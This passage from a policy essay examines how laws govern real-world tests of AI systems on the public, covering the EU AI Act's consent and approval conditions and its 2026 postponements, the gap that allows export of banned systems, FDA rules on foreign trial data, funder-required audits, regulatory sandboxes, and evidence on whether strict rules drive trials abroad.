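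The article also suggested that Britain's Online Safety Bill might help Kenyans, since it would cover any service with many British users. But under the version Parliament passed in 2023, companies' duties cover only how a service works in Britain and affects people there. A platform can therefore remove a dangerous feature in Britain and leave it running in Kenya without breaking the Act.

### The EU's conditions for real-world tests

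The EU's AI Act of 2024 has unusually detailed rules for testing AI on the public. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, grading students or influencing how people vote. According to the European Commission's *Recital 141*, the EU wanted to speed up the development of such systems by letting companies test them in real conditions, while protecting the people affected.

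RGPD's *Article 60*, a copy of the main provision, lists the conditions. Among other things, the company must:

- submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval;
- register the test in an EU database;
- finish within six months, with one possible extension of six more;
- obtain informed consent;
- make sure that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions;
- report serious incidents, and pay for any damage for which the law makes it liable.

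Before people agree to take part, the company must explain the test's purpose and length and any inconvenience it may cause. It must also tell them how to have a decision reversed and that they can leave at any time without giving a reason. They then receive a dated copy of their consent (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*).

A consultancy that followed these rules could not secretly test a persuasive chatbot on European voters. It might not be able to run the test during an election even with their consent, because nobody can reverse a vote. The consultancy could argue that voters are free to disregard the chatbot, so it is unclear how an authority would apply this condition to persuasion.

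The rules have three weak points. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company can usually treat the test as approved, so an understaffed authority will let tests go ahead without reviewing them. Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, as it might with face recognition in a crowd. Such a test must not have "any negative effect" on the people involved, but they can't easily complain about a test they don't know about. Police and border agencies also register their tests in a non-public part of the database.

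Many of the products most relevant to influence, such as ordinary chatbots, companion apps and social media feeds, are generally not high-risk under the Act, so companies can experiment with them without meeting these conditions. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws. It also exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)), but not tests on the public in real conditions.

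### Later deadlines and wider testing

In July 2026 the EU changed the Act and postponed much of it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| Rule | Original date | Date after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and other conditions for real-world tests | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
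| Main duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one national scheme for supervised trials in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The change also let companies run real-world tests of high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. Individual countries may allow tests of AI in cars, aircraft and machinery, but must first adopt rules that include most of the same protections.

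The EU said the delay was mainly because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities that would enforce the Act were ready on time. The authorities' lateness is a particular concern for real-world tests because of the 30-day rule.

The new dates also give a company that wants to learn how its tool performs good reason to sell it instead of running a test. Until December 2027, a company can start selling a tool that screens job applicants without meeting the Act's main high-risk duties. To release the same tool as a test, it needs a plan, approval and everyone's consent. A tool already on sale by the deadline generally stays exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, although tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

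### Selling abroad what the EU bans at home

Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the EU's AI Act "a product safety legislation at heart". The Act aims to make products safe for the European market, so it does not forbid companies from exporting AI systems that are illegal inside the EU.

The gap comes from the EU AI Act's definitions. The Act bans companies from "placing on the market" certain systems, including some that manipulate people. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, an annotated copy of the amended text, shows that this phrase means first making a system available on the EU market. The term for supplying a system directly to a user is also limited to use in the EU. So a European company with an app that undresses people in photographs could apparently stop selling it in the EU on 2 December 2026 and keep selling it in Nigeria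 without breaking the Act, though other laws might prevent this.

The ban may still apply to a company that runs a forbidden system itself. The Act covers organisations based in the EU that use AI, so a Berlin consultancy that used AI to manipulate Nigerian voters from its own office might be breaking the law. The case against it would be much weaker if it sold the software to a political party in Lagos to run itself.

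Amnesty International and other groups asked for an export ban while the EU was negotiating the Act. The EU already bans exports of equipment whose only practical use is execution or torture, and it requires licences to export some surveillance technology. A similar ban for AI would be harder to enforce, because a company can send software abroad in seconds or have a subsidiary outside the EU write it. But it would at least stop European companies from openly advertising such products to foreign governments.

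### Evidence that a regulator can refuse

Medicine has a rule that applies to trials abroad without giving any regulator power over another country. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts data from a foreign drug trial only if the researchers followed "good clinical practice". An independent ethics committee must have reviewed the trial, participants must have given informed consent, and the FDA must be able to check the data, by visiting the site if necessary. Since 2019 a similar rule has covered medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease.

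The rule works because the company needs the regulator's approval to sell the drug in the world's most profitable market. A trial without proper consent may cost less, but it is a poor investment if the company can't use the results to get that approval.

A company that seeks FDA approval using only foreign data must also show that the results apply to American patients and medical practice. In 2022 the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a cancer drug that its makers had tested only in China, and asked for a trial in several countries.

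Regulators enforce this rule only weakly. In 2008, 80% of the drug and biological product applications the FDA approved contained foreign data, but the agency inspected only 0.7% of foreign trial sites, compared with 1.9% of American ones. Regulators have also been quicker to punish unreliable data than mistreatment of participants. In 2015 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of generic medicines after French inspectors found that staff at GVK Biosciences, an Indian testing company, had manipulated heart recordings.

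An AI regulator could copy this rule wherever it already decides whether a product may be sold. The EU, for example, will require makers of high-risk systems to document how they tested them. The EU could refuse to count foreign tests unless participants had the protections that Article 60 gives Europeans. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult, which had ethics review and written consent, would probably qualify, so the rule need not exclude good research from poorer countries.

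It would do much less about influence tools. A consultancy doesn't need a regulator's approval to sell its services, and a chatbot company doesn't need approval to change a chatbot's personality, so neither has to submit evidence that a regulator could refuse. A company could also experiment carelessly in one country, learn what works, and then run a small, proper trial and show the regulator only that one.

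American regulators have partly addressed this last problem by ordering companies to delete algorithms built from improperly obtained data. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data it had collected deceptively from Facebook users, along with any algorithms derived from it. The company had already collapsed, but in 2021 the commission imposed a similar order on Everalbum, which was still in business and had trained face recognition on pictures from a photo app it had since closed. These orders go further than the Kenyan judgment against World, which covered only personal data. But employees can still remember what they learned, and the orders depend on a regulator finding out where the training data came from.

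### Audits as a condition of funding

Development banks and foundations pay for many AI systems in poorer countries, and they can set conditions that a weak local regulator can't. Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose that these funders require independent audits. The funder would budget for an audit as part of the project, scale it to the system's power over people and continue it after launch. The contract, agreed before anyone knew the findings, would also require the audit to be published, so that a ministry could not suppress an embarrassing report.

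Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million spent each year specifically on AI for development. As far as they know, none of these institutions requires an independent audit. The World Bank's rules on environmental and social harm, which borrowers must follow, do not mention AI. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic projects, mostly in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that Anthropic's own benchmarks would be used to judge systems built on its models.

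Some audits have already happened because a funder wanted them. Assessors supported by the German development agency GIZ reviewed thirteen AI projects in Africa and Asia, using documents, code and data that the developers shared. One project estimated coffee yields in Uganda from farmers' photographs. The assessors advised it to include more women in its training data and to remove farmers' names before publishing anything, changes that take little work while a system is new. But nobody rewarded the developers for following the advice or penalised them for ignoring it.

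The paper's best precedent is the registration of medical trials. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and registrations in the main American database tripled within two years. The paper also reports that the share of large publicly funded heart trials with positive results fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% afterwards. That comparison is less conclusive because it covers only 55 trials and divides them at 2000 rather than 2005. The drop could also partly reflect improvements in ordinary treatment, which make it harder for a new treatment to do better.

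Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring algorithms to publish a yearly bias audit. Researchers checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law lets employers judge for themselves whether their software has enough influence on hiring to be covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. A funder could avoid this problem by naming the system in the contract and holding back the last payment until the audit is public.

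Funders have their own reasons to avoid bad news, however. An international institution paid for the Latin American system that scores children and prompted the audit that nobody released. A government that dislikes the conditions may also find another lender. The proposal would not cover companies that use their own money, so it would not have affected Facebook's feed test, World's scans or any campaign run by SCL. It is best suited to public systems for welfare, health and education, where people usually can't refuse to take part.

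### Waiving a rule and keeping its protection

In a regulatory sandbox, a government suspends a rule for a supervised test, as Utah did for AI prescriptions. A sandbox can protect people better than an ordinary launch, but it can also be little more than permission to ignore the law.

The safeguards needed when a state suspends a rule depend on what the rule was for. A law that only a licensed doctor may prescribe ensures that the person deciding is competent and that a patient can hold someone responsible for a mistake. A state that waives this law for an AI needs other ways to do both. It might require a doctor to check the AI's decisions and make the company insure patients against harm. Requiring only a monthly report would not replace either protection.

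In the EU's sandboxes, companies remain liable for harm to other people, although they avoid fines under the AI Act if they follow the agreed plan in good faith. Real-world tests inside a sandbox need safeguards agreed with the authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 58*. The use of personal data in a sandbox must not lead to decisions that affect the people it describes, a condition that WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) calls "particularly challenging". For example, a company could use old welfare records to see whom its model would have flagged as a fraud risk, but could not cut off anyone's payments as a result.

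Stopping rules also need to be specific. A regulator that promises to end a trial "if serious problems emerge" will face pressure to excuse each problem as minor, especially if the government has publicly welcomed the company. It is safer to agree before the trial on the number and kind of errors that will end it. Patients and users should be able to report harm directly to the regulator, because a company may miss a problem or choose not to report it.

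Governments tend to judge regulatory sandboxes by how much they help companies. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that start-ups in Britain's financial sandbox raised about 15% more capital after joining. That is a benefit, since good products need investors. But the figure doesn't measure whether customers were safer, and a country that abandoned its rules might also attract investors.

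Poorer countries could use the same model. If Kenya wanted to attract trials of farming or health apps, it could offer companies a quick decision in return for informed consent, insurance and published results. This would give careful companies a reason to come and Kenya's researchers evidence they could use.

### Whether strict rules drive trials away

The main argument against all these rules is that they delay useful products or send trials to places with even less protection. Both do happen. European law delayed several AI assistants, and Uber took its self-driving cars to Arizona to avoid California's permits.

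Medical trials provide the best evidence on a larger scale. In 2004 the EU began applying stricter, more uniform rules to clinical trials. According to European Commission figures, applications to run trials fell by 25% between 2007 and 2011, and the average delay before a trial could start rose to 152 days. The Commission accepted that the rules were partly to blame and later replaced them. But this period also included the financial crisis, and drug companies were moving trials to Asia to save money.

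India's experience is more relevant to the testing-ground debate because the country had become a popular place for foreign clinical trials. After reports of deaths and poor consent, the government tightened its rules in 2013. Companies had to compensate people injured in trials, and researchers had to record vulnerable participants' consent on video. New trials fell sharply, and the US National Institutes of Health suspended about 40 of its own. In 2019 India kept the duty to compensate people but set deadlines for officials to decide on applications to run trials. This suggests that a country can reduce some of the delay while still protecting participants.

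A fall in trials doesn't show that they moved somewhere laxer, because some may have moved to stricter countries and others may never have happened. Research on phone apps has the same limitation. Economists found that the EU's data protection law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the number of new ones. This is a serious loss if some of the missing apps would have been good, but it is evidence that developers abandoned products, not that they moved experiments to Africa.

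Companies' threats to leave are even weaker evidence. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. In 2025 Meta told a Nigerian court that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram there because of regulators' demands, but it settled with the data regulator instead. Nigeria has tens of millions of Facebook users, so it can defy such a threat more safely than Malawi can.

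The risk of driving trials away is greatest for a small country that acts alone, since a company can get much the same results in a neighbouring country. Neighbouring countries could reduce this risk by adopting the same conditions. Rules that apply to evidence wherever it was gathered reduce it further, because a drug company that moves its trial from India to another country still has to satisfy the FDA if it wants to sell the drug in the United States.

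Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a health app would prevent 100 deaths a year in one country. If the app works as its maker expects, a rule that delays it by six months leads to about 50 deaths. If the app is flawed and would cause 100 deaths a year, the same rule prevents about 50. Nobody knows which is true before the trial, so the case for delay depends on whether the authority uses the time to find out. An ethics committee that reads the plan within a month can catch a dangerous flaw without holding up a good app for long. If the authority leaves the file unopened for six months, it delays good and bad apps equally and then lets both through.
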